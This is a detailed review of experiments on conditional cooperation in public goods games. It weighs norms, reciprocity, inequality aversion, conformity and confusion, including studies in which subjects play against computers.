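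A social norm can make cooperation conditional even for someone who feels nothing towards the other members of her group. Suppose she believes in a rule that everybody should give half of their 20 tokens. If most people give 10, she sees that the rule is being followed and gives 10 as well. If most give nothing, she concludes that people here don't follow it and keeps her tokens, without being angry with anyone or wanting to punish them.

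In Bicchieri's formal version, a person's utility is her earnings minus k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes anyone. If everyone else gives 10, each token she holds back saves her 0.6 and costs each of the others 0.4. She therefore complies if 0.4 × k is greater than 0.6, which means k must be above 1.5. If too few others comply, the norm no longer applies to her and the penalty disappears.

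The predicted slope depends on what the rule requires. A rule to give half produces a jump from 0 to 10 tokens once enough people follow it, while a rule to give what others give produces a slope of 1. This flexibility is a weakness, because a researcher who can choose the rule after seeing the data can explain almost any table. To test the theory, researchers have to measure separately what people expect others to do and what they think others approve of.

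*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) used a dictator game to separate beliefs about what others do from beliefs about what others think is right. Participants received information that pointed towards either fairness or selfishness. When the two kinds of belief conflicted, beliefs about what other dictators did predicted how much people shared, and beliefs about what others thought was right made no significant further difference. In that experiment at least, sharing seems to have depended mostly on what people expected others to do, which makes norm-following hard to distinguish from conformity.

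Guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down, can also lead people to give more when they think others expect more from them. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, varied how they described a single-round public goods game. The descriptions changed what people expected others to give, what they thought others expected from them, and how much they contributed. The results fit both guilt aversion and reciprocity, which predicts that people's contributions depend on what they expect others to give.

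### What each motive predicts

The table compares three situations. In the first, the other group members choose their own contributions. In the second, a computer draws their contributions at random, and these still go into the shared pool. In the third, the player learns what people in another group chose to contribute to their own pool, while contributions in her own group stay the same.

| Motive | Group members choose | Computer draws at random | Another group chooses |
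|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | Gives more when they give more | Same response | No response, if she compares herself only with her own group |
| Reciprocity based only on intentions | Gives more when they give more | No response | No response |
| Reciprocity based on intentions and outcomes | Gives more when they give more | Weaker response | No response |
| Wish to fit in | Gives more when they give more | No response | Gives more if she wants to be like them |
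| Learning from others | Gives more when they give more | No response | Gives more if she thinks they know what is sensible |
| Norm-following | Gives more when they give more | No response | Gives more if she thinks they follow the same norm |

Researchers can't use the three situations to distinguish conformity, learning and norm-following, so they would have to vary something else. Making contributions public should strengthen the wish to fit in, explaining the game better should reduce how much players learn from others' contributions, and telling people what others approve of should affect norm-followers most. A response to random contributions is also hard to interpret, because a player who sees a high number on her screen may simply enter a high number herself.

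## Experiments that separate the motives

Researchers have tried to separate the motives for conditional cooperation in two ways. Some change who or what determines the other players' contributions and check whether people still respond to those contributions. Others change the payoff from contributing to find out when people stop matching what others give. The results differ most on reciprocity, which explains two-thirds of the response in one experiment and almost none in another.

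### Following another group

In *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) tested whether people follow others whose contributions bring them no benefit. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, gives the design in detail. In Amsterdam, 156 subjects played in groups of six, with 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5. All of them saw their own group's contributions, and half also saw those of a second group, whose pool paid them nothing.

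The researchers wanted every subject to react to the same contributions, but they didn't want to deceive anyone. Each subject therefore faced 13 situations, knowing that only one was real and would determine her earnings. The researchers had made up the contributions in the other 12. She couldn't tell which situation was real, so she had reason to treat each one as if it counted.

In four of the invented situations, the subject's own group and a second group were each either generous or ungenerous. Members of generous groups gave about 9 tokens on average, and members of ungenerous ones gave 1 or less. The table shows the average response of the 78 subjects who saw both groups.

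| | Second group gives little | Second group gives a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Own group gives little | 2.45 | 2.77 |
| Own group gives a lot | 3.97 | 4.83 |

Subjects contributed an average of 1.79 tokens more when their own group was generous (1.52 or 2.06, depending on the second group) and 0.59 more when the second group was generous (0.32 or 0.86, depending on their own group). Since the second group couldn't affect a subject's earnings, the 0.59 looks like conformity. If the response to a subject's own group includes the same amount of conformity and the rest is reciprocity, conformity accounts for a third of the 1.79 and reciprocity for two-thirds. The evidence for any conformity is fairly weak (p = 0.049).

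Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, object that one third is probably too low. The members of a subject's own group had also seen the second group's contributions before choosing. If they gave a lot after seeing the second group give little, the subject might assume they had a good reason, and follow them more readily than she would follow the second group. People may also be more inclined to copy those who resemble them, and group membership was almost all that subjects knew about one another. Bardsley and Sausgruber themselves accept that conformity could explain the whole response.

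One third could also be too high. Part of the 0.59 could be anchoring, because seeing high numbers on a screen may lead people to enter higher numbers themselves, whoever the numbers describe. The other two-thirds needn't be reciprocity either, because a subject who dislikes earning more than others in her group would also give more when they do.

### Removing one motive at a time

Katuščák and Miklánek tried to separate all of these motives in one experiment. They had 191 students in Prague play in groups of four, with 10 tokens each. They set the marginal return at 0.75 so that many subjects would cooperate conditionally. After making an unconditional contribution, each subject filled in four contribution tables, in varying order. Every table had 11 rows, for averages from 0 to 10, but the source of the averages differed.

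| Table | What determines the others' contributions | What the number in each row describes |
|---|---|---|
| Own choices | Their unconditional contributions | The others' average |
| Outsiders' choices | The unconditional contributions of three people outside the group | The others' average |
| Random contributions | A computer | The others' average |
| Unrelated numbers | A computer | The average of three separate random numbers |

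Basing the other members' contributions on outsiders' choices removes reciprocity as a motive. If the other members contribute 8 tokens each because three outsiders chose that amount, those members haven't been kind to the subject. She may still take the outsiders' choices as a guide to what is normal or sensible, which would give her a reason to conform.

With random contributions, she has nobody to follow, but inequality aversion can still make her give more.

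The unrelated numbers remove this reason too, because the others contribute about 5 tokens on average whatever number appears in the row. A subject who understands the situation therefore has no reason to vary her answers. If her contributions still rise with the number, Katuščák and Miklánek attribute the increase to residual factors, mainly confusion and anchoring.

They calculate each motive's share by dividing the fall in the slope when they remove it by the slope in the first table.

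| Table | Slope | Conditional cooperators | Motive removed | Share of the first slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 0.495 | 57.6% | – | – |
| Outsiders' choices | 0.492 | 56.0% | Reciprocity | 0.5% |
| Random contributions | 0.440 | 52.9% | Conformity | About 10% |
| Unrelated numbers | 0.322 | 40.8% | Inequality aversion | About 24% |

The final slope of 0.322 is about two-thirds of the original. Subjects gave about 3 tokens more when the row showed 10 than when it showed 0, even though the number gave no information about anyone's contribution. The fall attributed to inequality aversion is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The evidence for conformity is weaker, with a p-value of 0.08.

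These labels are broader than the motives they name. For example, someone who responds to outsiders' generosity by being generous to a third person counts as conformist here. A response to the members' own choices could come from guilt or reciprocity, but the distinction matters little because the two together explain almost nothing.

Reciprocity's share rises to 8.3% if the analysis includes only the 110 people who were conditional cooperators in the first table. This figure is probably too high, because some of the 110 will have filled in a rising table partly by chance, and their next table would tend to be flatter whatever the researchers changed.

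### Whether subjects noticed the difference

Subjects who got the unrelated numbers first responded to them even more strongly, with a slope of 0.473. So the response probably wasn't just a result of subjects filling in several similar tables and not noticing that the numbers now meant something else. Those who got the unrelated numbers first could still have misread the instructions, which explained the source of the numbers only at the end.

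Katuščák and Miklánek therefore ran a second experiment with 120 new subjects. Half filled in only the table for the members' own choices, and the other half filled in only the table with unrelated numbers. The new instructions described two computers, one for the contributions and one for the numbers in the table, and stated that the two had no connection. Subjects also took a short quiz, and the experimenter explained any answers they got wrong.

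| Sample | Slope, own choices | Slope, unrelated numbers | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all tables | 0.495 | 0.322 | 65% |
| First experiment, each subject's first table | 0.599 | 0.473 | 79% |
| Second experiment, everyone | 0.475 | 0.282 | 59% |
| Second experiment, perfect quiz scores | 0.542 | 0.243 | 45% |

Comparing the numbers of conditional cooperators instead of the slopes gives a residual share of 54% for all participants in the second experiment and 43% for those with perfect scores. The paper concludes that residual factors account for at least 40% of conditional cooperation.

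The 40% minimum is uncertain. The estimate of 45% has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 20% to 70%. Restricting the sample to perfect scores may also have made the two groups less comparable, since 80% of those with the ordinary table passed but only 68% of those with unrelated numbers did. Still, a residual of zero is hard to reconcile with any of these results.

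Some subjects may have entered rising amounts because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Using earlier measurements of such effects, Katuščák and Miklánek calculate that this could explain at most 22% of the slope for unrelated numbers.

The published estimate that the rest of conditional cooperation is about 70% inequality aversion and 30% conformity comes from the first experiment alone. The second experiment doesn't help to separate these two motives because it left out the two tables in between.

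Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011), in *Unravelling conditional cooperation*, compared reciprocity, inequality aversion and anchoring in a game where each extra token cost more to contribute than the last. They conclude that, among conditional cooperators, inequality aversion mattered more than reciprocity and anchoring mattered little. Katuščák and Miklánek instead infer from the paper's regressions that anchoring and inequality aversion were about equally important and reciprocity was marginal, though they note that reciprocity looks more important when the analysis sorts people into types. The experiment is weak support for either interpretation because the game was complicated and fewer people cooperated conditionally than in linear games.

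### Whether the motives add up

The shares make sense only if each motive adds the same amount to the slope regardless of which other motives are present. This is a strong assumption, because a person can have several reasons to match others, each of which would be enough on its own.

Suppose that 50 of 100 players are inequality averse and match their group's contributions exactly, and that 40 copy whatever number they see if they have no better way to choose. Twenty players have both traits, so with random contributions, 70 match the number in the row. With unrelated numbers, 40 still do. Katuščák and Miklánek's method would attribute 40/70, or 57%, of the matching to anchoring and 43% to inequality aversion. If the researchers could remove anchoring first, 50 players would still match, and inequality aversion would account for 71%. The 20 players with both traits count towards whichever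 motive the researchers remove last.

In the Prague experiment, the researchers removed reciprocity first and never removed the residual factors. If motives overlap, this order understates reciprocity and overstates the residual. At a marginal return of 0.75, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts exact matching by anyone with a β above 0.25, so many subjects may have had enough reason to match without considering intentions. The experiment therefore shows that intentions added almost nothing to the other motives, but reciprocity could still matter without them.

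The residual could also be too small. A confused player might think that contributing pays off better when others contribute too, as in a joint investment. She would match random contributions but ignore unrelated numbers, so the method would count her confusion as inequality aversion.

Individual answers give some reason to doubt that the motives add up. In Prague, about 78 people were conditional cooperators when the numbers were unrelated to the others' choices, but about 12 of them had not been when the numbers described those choices. If anchoring alone could produce a rising table, these 12 should have filled one in both times. Either their answers were erratic, or they relied less on the anchor when they had useful information.

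The Amsterdam experiment allows another rough check because it varied the two groups' contributions independently. If the two influences simply added up, a generous second group would have raised a subject's contributions by the same amount whatever her own group gave. It raised them by 0.32 tokens when her own group gave little and by 0.86 when it gave a lot. This suggests that the two influences reinforced each other, but individual contributions varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. Conformity's share is 21% (0.32/1.52) using the smaller effects in the table and 42% (0.86/2.06) using the larger ones.

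### Changing what contributing pays

Fallucchi and colleagues (2022) test the motives without adding them up, using variants of the standard game. In the simplest variant, the first token a player keeps is worth £1.15, and each further token 6p less than the one before. The 13th is worth 43p and the 14th 37p. A token in the pool still pays her 40p, so she earns most by keeping 13 and contributing 7.

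Suppose the other three players contribute 3 tokens each. If a player matches them instead of contributing 7, she keeps 4 more tokens, worth £1.12, but every player receives £1.60 less from the pool. She loses 48p, and the others lose £1.60 each. Matching a contribution below 7 therefore leaves everyone with less money, while matching one above 7 costs her money but helps the group, as in the standard game.

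The strong conditional cooperators, who made up 27% of the 148 participants, typically gave at least 7 tokens and matched the others' contributions only above that level. In another variant, the most profitable contribution fell from 9 tokens to 2 as the others' average rose from 0 to 20. The typical strong conditional cooperator in that variant gave 9 tokens when the others' average was 0, 7 when it was 7, and more as it rose further.

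People who match others simply to conform, or because they think the researchers want them to, would do so whether the others gave 3 tokens or 15. Only four of the 148 participants consistently gave less than the most profitable amount in all three variants, and two of them were strong conditional cooperators. This is good evidence that most people who match closely in the standard game understand what they are doing.

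Inequality aversion doesn't fit well either. When the others give 3 tokens, contributing a seventh token earns a player 3p more but puts her another 37p behind each of them. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she contributes it only if her α is below about 0.08. To match others who give all 20, she must give up a token worth £1.15 for a return of 40p, which requires a β of at least 0.65. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, so under their model no player would both contribute the seventh token in the first case and match the others in the second.

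People who wanted to punish unkindness would contribute less to ungenerous groups. By giving 6 tokens instead of 7, a player could take 40p from each of three people who gave little, while losing 3p herself. Strong conditional cooperators typically didn't do this. However, giving fewer than 7 tokens also lowers the giver's own earnings, so participants may have seen low contributions as mistakes rather than unkindness.

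Fallucchi and colleagues prefer an explanation based on a norm of giving at least as much as the others. In their formula, a player whose contribution falls short of the others' average has a utility of:

U = own earnings − ρ × (others' average − own contribution)²

In the standard game, giving one token less than the others saves a player 0.6 but carries a penalty of ρ, so she matches them exactly if ρ is above about 0.6. Giving more than the others carries no penalty. In the variants, if the others give less than the most profitable amount, she can therefore give that amount without breaking the norm. Sugden's principle of reciprocity makes the same prediction when the others all give the same amount, because it sets only a minimum contribution.

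The formula works less well for weak conditional cooperators. Fallucchi and colleagues estimate a ρ of 0.015 to 0.03 for them. With a ρ of 0.03, a player in the standard game would give 10 tokens less than the others' average, and would give nothing unless that average exceeded 10. But weak conditional cooperators usually give about half of the others' average, even when it is low.

Payoffs also affect how many people return cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. In four of the games in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, both players earned 500 points if both cooperated and 400 if both defected. The games differed in how much a second mover gained by defecting against a cooperator (G) and how much the first mover lost as a result (L). Defecting puts the second mover G + L points ahead, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula she cooperates if her β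 is above G/(G + L). The table shows how many of 106 online workers and 143 students chose to cooperate only with a cooperator.

| Second mover's gain | First mover's loss | β needed to cooperate | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 460 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 100 | 320 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 300 | 460 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 300 | 320 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

Conditional cooperation becomes less common as the required β rises, with one small exception among the students. But this isn't evidence for inequality aversion over reciprocity, because in Rabin's theory people also weigh kindness against money.

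Selfish people who sometimes make mistakes could produce the same pattern. They would make more mistakes when defecting gains them less. They might also make more when defecting hurts the first mover more, because a first mover who fears a large loss is less likely to cooperate, so the second mover's response to cooperation is less likely to matter.

To separate mistakes from concern for others, the researchers had 97 second movers choose in 64 further games. About 12% always maximised their own earnings and 6% always cooperated. Most of the rest varied their choices with the payoffs, and 66% of all second movers gave significant positive weight to the first mover's earnings. This is good evidence that mistakes aren't the whole explanation. However, second movers chose only how to respond to cooperation, because the rules made them defect if the first mover defected. An altruist who would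 cooperate whatever the first mover did would also give positive weight to the first mover's earnings, so the estimates don't explain why people's generosity depends on what others do.

### What others do and what they approve of

A social norm could also affect contributions through beliefs about what others approve of, which neither the Prague experiment nor Fallucchi and colleagues measured. Someone who thinks she should never give less than the rest of her group might follow this rule even when a computer sets the others' contributions. She would then respond to random contributions and ignore unrelated numbers, just as an inequality-averse person would. The quarter of conditional cooperation that Katuščák and Miklánek attribute to inequality aversion may therefore include norm-following.

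Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game varied beliefs about both what others do and what others approve of. But the recipient contributes nothing, so the result doesn't show how approval affects people's willingness to match contributions.

People who want approval might give more when others can see their contributions. Bardsley and Sausgruber expected this, and told some subjects in certain situations that the second group would see what they gave. These subjects gave about 4.9 tokens on average when they thought the second group would see, and 5.2 when they thought it wouldn't. The researchers suggest that people may be embarrassed to be seen giving a lot when others give little. The audience consisted of anonymous strangers, so the result is weak evidence about donations that friends or colleagues can see.

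### Why the results differ

The estimates of conformity from Amsterdam and Prague are closer than their percentages suggest. In Amsterdam, subjects gave 0.59 tokens more when the second group's average was about 8.3 tokens higher, a slope of 0.07. In Prague, conformity accounted for a slope of 0.05. Its share was larger in Amsterdam mainly because subjects there responded much less to their own group, with a slope of about 0.22 versus 0.50 in Prague.

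Differences in design could explain the weaker response in Amsterdam. Contributing a token cost 0.5 there and 0.25 in Prague, so matching others was twice as expensive. Subjects in Amsterdam also responded to one situation at a time, whereas a contribution table shows every possible average at once, which may encourage people to vary their answers.

The disagreement about reciprocity arises partly because studies label similar effects differently. Subtracting the 0.07 for conformity from the Amsterdam slope of 0.22 leaves 0.15, which Bardsley and Sausgruber attribute to reciprocity. That is close to the 0.12 that Katuščák and Miklánek attribute to inequality aversion, and the Amsterdam experiment can't distinguish the two. The reanalysis of repeated games by Ashley and colleagues also favoured inequality aversion over reciprocity, although players who stayed in the same groups could have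 acted for strategic reasons.

The disagreement about confusion arises partly because the claims cover different groups of people. Katuščák and Miklánek average their slopes over all participants, while Fallucchi and colleagues' main claim is about strong conditional cooperators. Among participants who sometimes gave less than the most profitable amount, about half were weak conditional cooperators and only about a quarter were strong ones. Many people could therefore be deliberately matching what others give, while some participants in the same experiment respond to meaningless numbers.

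Fallucchi and colleagues also made their games easier to understand by labelling each token with what it would earn if kept or contributed. This seems to have helped, since only 6% of their free riders made a positive unconditional contribution, compared with 22% in three earlier experiments by Fischbacher and others. The participants who seemed most confused gave about 10 tokens whatever the others did. They took an average of 201 seconds to answer the practice questions, while free riders and conditional cooperators took less than two minutes. Confused people in this experiment apparently tended to split their tokens evenly, whereas many in Prague followed the number they were shown.

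## Whether confusion about the game produces the pattern

Someone who doesn't understand how contributions determine her earnings may fill in the contribution table the same way as someone who cares about the other players. The residual share that Katuščák and Miklánek found in Prague suggests that such people are common. Researchers can also look for them by replacing the other players with computers. A token put into a pool shared with three computers costs the giver 0.6 tokens and helps nobody, since computers have no use for money. If she still gives more when the computers give more, she can't be acting out of concern for them. And if people respond to computers as they do to other people, their response to other people may not show concern either.

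If people behaved similarly towards computers and other people, the comparison would give no evidence of a social motive, but it would not show that they have none. Someone who matches computers' contributions by mistake might have matched people's out of fairness if she had understood the game.

### Ordinary games with computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, compared two versions of a ten-round game with 50 tokens a round and a marginal return of 0.5. In one, 20 students at the University of Arizona played in fixed groups of four. In the other, 32 students each played with three computers. Before each round, these students read how many tokens the computers would contribute in total and that their own choices would not change this total. It was three-quarters of the average contributed by groups of four people in the same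 round. In the first round, the groups of people had averaged 124 tokens, so the computers contributed 93.

Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with computers. Houser and Kurzban assume that people are equally confused in both versions, so they attribute 28.6/52.8, or 54%, of ordinary contributions to confusion. In a questionnaire, one participant claimed to have earned more by putting tokens into the pool, although each token there returned only half its value to the contributor.

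Contributions to computers fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while contributions in the human groups fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban conclude that declining confusion could explain the whole fall in the human groups. But if we apply their assumption round by round, giving for social reasons would have risen from 16% of tokens in the first round (62 − 46) to 37% in the last (51 − 14), even as total contributions fell. It seems more likely that the students who played with computers worked out the game faster.

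They had a reason to do so. Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005) point out in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* that these students saw the others' contributions before choosing, while students in the human groups saw them only afterwards. The two versions therefore differed in more than whether the other players were people.

Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, removed this difference by giving each player a twin. At Georgia State University, 80 students played in groups of four people, and another 80 each played with three computers. If one student's partners contributed 10, 5 and 0 tokens in a round, her twin's computers contributed the same amounts in that round. Each twin also had a sealed envelope containing the computers' choices for the whole experiment, and could open it at the end to check that nobody had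 changed them.

The students contributed 32.5% of their tokens when playing with people and 16.8% when playing with computers, which puts the share of contributions due to confusion at 52%, close to Houser and Kurzban's figure. But Ferraro and Vossler disagree that confusion fades. Their participants who played with computers were still contributing about 10% of their tokens in round 25, and gave less over time mainly because the computers' contributions were falling. Cotten and colleagues call such players herders. A herder takes other players' contributions as a hint about what earns the most, so she gives more after they give more, just as a conditional cooperator does.

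Some players may also have a definite but mistaken idea of the game. Many people in Ferraro and Vossler's focus group thought that contributing would earn them more if the others contributed too. Such a player may be comparing only what she earns when everyone contributes with what she earns when nobody does, and overlooking that she would earn even more by keeping her tokens while the others contribute. The contributions she enters in her table then rise with the others' average even though she is selfish.

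Confusion can also look like altruism. Cotten and colleagues had 53 students in Tennessee make ten separate decisions, each with 25 tokens, under different payoffs. Raising the marginal return in a group of four from 0.4 to 0.8 increased the average contribution by 4.7 tokens among students playing with people and by 5.0 among those playing with computers, whose contributions benefited no one else. Researchers often attribute such an increase to altruism, since a contribution then does others more good. The students playing with computers may have contributed more because a mistaken contribution cost them less at the higher return.

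### Contribution tables for people and for computers

Half or more of the contributions in these games could therefore come from confusion, but the size of contributions doesn't show how many people respond to what others give. To find that out, subjects have to fill in the contribution table with computers as partners. Ferraro and Vossler tried this with 40 people, and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West with 72 in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016). ZME Science reports that 50% of the subjects in the 2016 experiment were conditional cooperators and 21% were free riders. Among the original Zurich students, who had played with people, the figures were 50% and 30%. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that the conditional cooperators in the 2016 experiment were more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game.

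Both experiments compared their subjects with other researchers' subjects, who might have differed in other ways. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) instead had each of 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for three human partners and once for three computers. The game had the standard payoffs, and both tables could affect earnings. Subjects read that each computer would contribute a random amount between 0 and 20, and they had to click a button to confirm that they understood they were playing only with computers.

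| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average entry in the table | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Exact matching in every row | 10% | 8% |

Contributions to computers were 89% as large as contributions to people. Most subjects also responded similarly in both tables. About 65% were conditional cooperators with both people and computers, 9% were free riders with both, and only 7% cooperated conditionally with people but gave computers nothing. Burton-Chellew and colleagues consider only this last group true conditional cooperators.

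That definition is strict. It excludes a subject who matched people exactly but gave the computers a single token in one row, even though she gave far more when playing with people. The 7% is therefore a minimum. The average contributions are stronger evidence because they include these partial changes. If many people had cut their contributions sharply when nobody could benefit, the average would have fallen by much more than 0.8 tokens.

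The gap between people and computers was far wider in the ordinary games, where subjects gave only about half as much when grouped with computers as when grouped with people. Strategic giving may explain part of this difference, because it was possible in Houser and Kurzban's fixed groups of people but not with computers or in the table. The table's layout may also prompt unsure subjects to vary their answers.

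Burton-Chellew and colleagues tested how much the form matters by filling in some of the tables beforehand. For 64 subjects every box already contained 0, and for another 64 every box contained 20. Overwriting the numbers took only a little effort. When the boxes contained 0, 30% of the subjects were free riders when playing with computers, well above the 17% in the whole sample. When the boxes contained 20, only one of the 64 was. Subjects who understood the game and knew what they wanted would have had little reason to be swayed by these numbers.

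Laziness can't explain the rising tables, though. Leaving the boxes alone would have produced the same number in every row, but 58% of the subjects who started with zeros and 81% of those who started with 20s changed the numbers to rise with the computers' contributions.

### Explaining the game more thoroughly

If confusion produces conditional cooperation, explaining the game better should reduce it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, ran two experiments that required subjects to pass a quiz on the game's incentives before continuing. Answers to a further question about how to maximise earnings showed that only 2.5% of subjects in the first experiment and 4% in the second were confused. Subjects contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed significantly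 between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences play a crucial role when people play with people.

Settling the dispute depends on how large the difference is between playing with people and playing with computers, because Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found a significant difference. Despite the training, Wang and colleagues' subjects also gave more when the computers gave more. Wang and colleagues suggest that these subjects were following social norms. If so, cooperation with computers doesn't measure confusion, and the earlier experiments overestimated how confused people are.

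Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, took a more direct approach and told some subjects how to maximise their earnings. The 93 students in Munich played in groups of three, with 20 points each and a marginal return of 0.5. Of these, 45 read an extra paragraph explaining that a player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, and that the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. It also warned that anyone who gives more than the others will earn less than they do. All the students then filled in a contribution table and played ten ordinary rounds.

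| | Standard instructions | Best choices explained |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Free riders | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Average slope | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unconditional contribution | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 9.1 | 7.5 |

None of the differences is significant. Contributions were somewhat lower among the students who read the explanation, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Granulo and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.8 points in unconditional contributions, about 40% of the usual amount. The evidence on the slope is more informative. Given how much individual slopes varied, the explanation could plausibly have lowered the average slope by about 0.16 but is unlikely to have halved it.

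Students may also not have understood the explanation. Those who read it answered 81% of the practice questions correctly, compared with 75% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So either the standard instructions were already clear enough, or the explanation taught students little. Still, two-thirds of the students who had just read that contributing nothing always earns the most chose to give more when others gave more, and it seems unlikely that nearly all of them had misunderstood.

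Cotten and colleagues, who think confusion is widespread, report a small classroom trial with a similar result. They told 25 students that the game was about voluntary contributions to a public good and that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. Only three students then failed to work out that a player earns the most by contributing nothing. Yet students in the two classes contributed about 50% of their tokens at first and still contributed 40% in the tenth round. Classmates may be more generous to one another than strangers are, so the trial is weak evidence of how much people usually give. But it does show substantial cooperation in a group with little sign of confusion.

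*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compares a standard game with one in which players had only limited information. It concludes that confusion doesn't necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are, and that simple learning can't reproduce the changes in contributions over time that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

A better test would combine the two approaches and give the same explanation to people playing with computers. Granulo and colleagues expect clearer information to bring play against computers closer to the choice that earns the most. If contributions to computers collapsed but contributions to people did not, confusion would explain why participants had given to computers, but something else would have to explain why they give to people. Wang and colleagues' training comes close to this design, but without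 a comparison group that got ordinary instructions, their experiments can't show how much difference the training made.

### Two ways to ask whether people understand

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected to the missing comparison group, among other things, in their letter *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. In another letter, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) questioned the 4% figure. In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues had also asked the comprehension question from the 2016 study, and 74% of subjects got it wrong after passing the quiz.

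| | Wang and colleagues' question | The 2016 question |
|---|---|---|
| What subjects had to work out | How much to contribute to earn the most in a single round if the others have contributed 30 units | Whether the amount that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute |
| Correct answer | Zero | No |
| Wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' second experiment | 4% | 74% |

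The new question requires only a calculation. In the standard game, if the others have contributed 30 tokens in total, a player earns 32 by contributing nothing, 26 by contributing 10 and 20 by contributing everything. Someone who has practised such calculations can give the right answer without noticing that contributing nothing earns the most whatever the others contribute.

Answering the 2016 question correctly requires that general insight, so a player who thinks contributing is profitable when the others contribute too should get it wrong. Strømland and colleagues add that the question detects people who think their choice can influence the others within the same round, as it could if they moved first. The new question can't detect this mistake, because it treats the others' 30 units as given.

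Wang and colleagues argued that the 2016 question isn't directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. Strømland and colleagues are right that someone who fully understands the game should be able to answer both. But a player's earnings depend on what the others contribute, while her best choice doesn't. A subject who reads the question quickly could confuse the two and answer "yes" even though she knows that keeping her tokens always earns more.

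The 2016 question also refers to one round of a longer game, in which a selfish player might contribute to influence later rounds. Burton-Chellew and Guérin removed this ambiguity by asking about a one-round game. Still, only 25% of their 616 subjects answered correctly, and 72% answered "yes" or "sometimes".

In the same experiment, each subject made one decision with computers before the game with people and another after it, then answered the question. Before the game, 69% of those who later answered correctly gave the computers something, compared with 86% of the rest. After the game, 49% and 77% did. People who understood the game better were therefore less likely to waste money on computers. But about half of those who answered correctly had given money to computers shortly before, so this particular misunderstanding can't be the only reason people give to computers.

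Wang and colleagues found no significant link between subjects' answers to the 2016 question and their types. Strømland and colleagues reply that a sample of 72 was too small to detect one. If 74% answered wrongly, only about 19 people answered correctly, and a handful of unusual subjects among them could hide or create a difference. Strømland and colleagues point to an experiment with 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017). About 40% failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues' own, although they too had passed a quiz, and the mix of types differed substantially between confused people and the rest.

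Fosgaard and Wengström recommend the test from that experiment, in which subjects earned money for correctly answering six questions about what was best for themselves and for the group. Many got one or the other wrong. The amount of confusion also changed when the researchers described the game as taking from a common pool instead of giving to it, so no single percentage can describe how confused people are by public goods games in general.

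Other measures of confusion give different figures. Cotten and colleagues offered their 53 students $1.50 for naming the contribution that would have earned them the most, and 25% got it wrong, as did 30% in Ferraro and Vossler's experiment. Both figures are probably too low, since a player who wrongly thinks contributing pays if others contribute may still give the correct answer, zero, because it seems safe. Asking people whether they understood is even less reliable, because someone who has misread a game usually doesn't know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they hadn't fully understood the task.

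Wang and colleagues answered both letters. *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) argues in its subtitle that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024) also rejects confusion as an explanation. Minimising confusion is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't help with the many existing ones, including most of those behind the usual estimate that about 60% of people are conditional cooperators, because their subjects didn't receive the extra training.

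### Other reasons to cooperate with a computer

Some people may understand the payoffs and still cooperate with computers. They might want to please the experimenter, for example, or avoid looking greedy. Houser and Kurzban also mention that a subject could give to save the researchers money, although few are likely to care much about that. Three other explanations deserve more attention.

One explanation for giving to computers is that the experiment's form and wording suggest what to do. The effect of the numbers already filled in supports this. So does an experiment by Ferraro and Vossler, cited by Fosgaard and Wengström, in which people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments, which people expect to pay off. But the table can't be the whole explanation, because 82% of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's subjects gave something in their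 first decision with computers, when they chose a single number and had no table to fill in. They gave 41% of their tokens on average. The table's layout better explains why contributions rise from row to row than why people contribute at all.

Subjects might also doubt that their partners are computers. Ferraro and Vossler's sealed envelopes were meant to prevent this, and the laboratory in Lausanne forbids researchers to deceive subjects and tells subjects so. Burton-Chellew and colleagues add that distrustful subjects may instead suspect that their human partners are really computers. Without a measure of what subjects believed, we can't rule out that disbelief explains some of the cooperation with computers, but it seems unlikely to explain why two-thirds of subjects responded to them conditionally.

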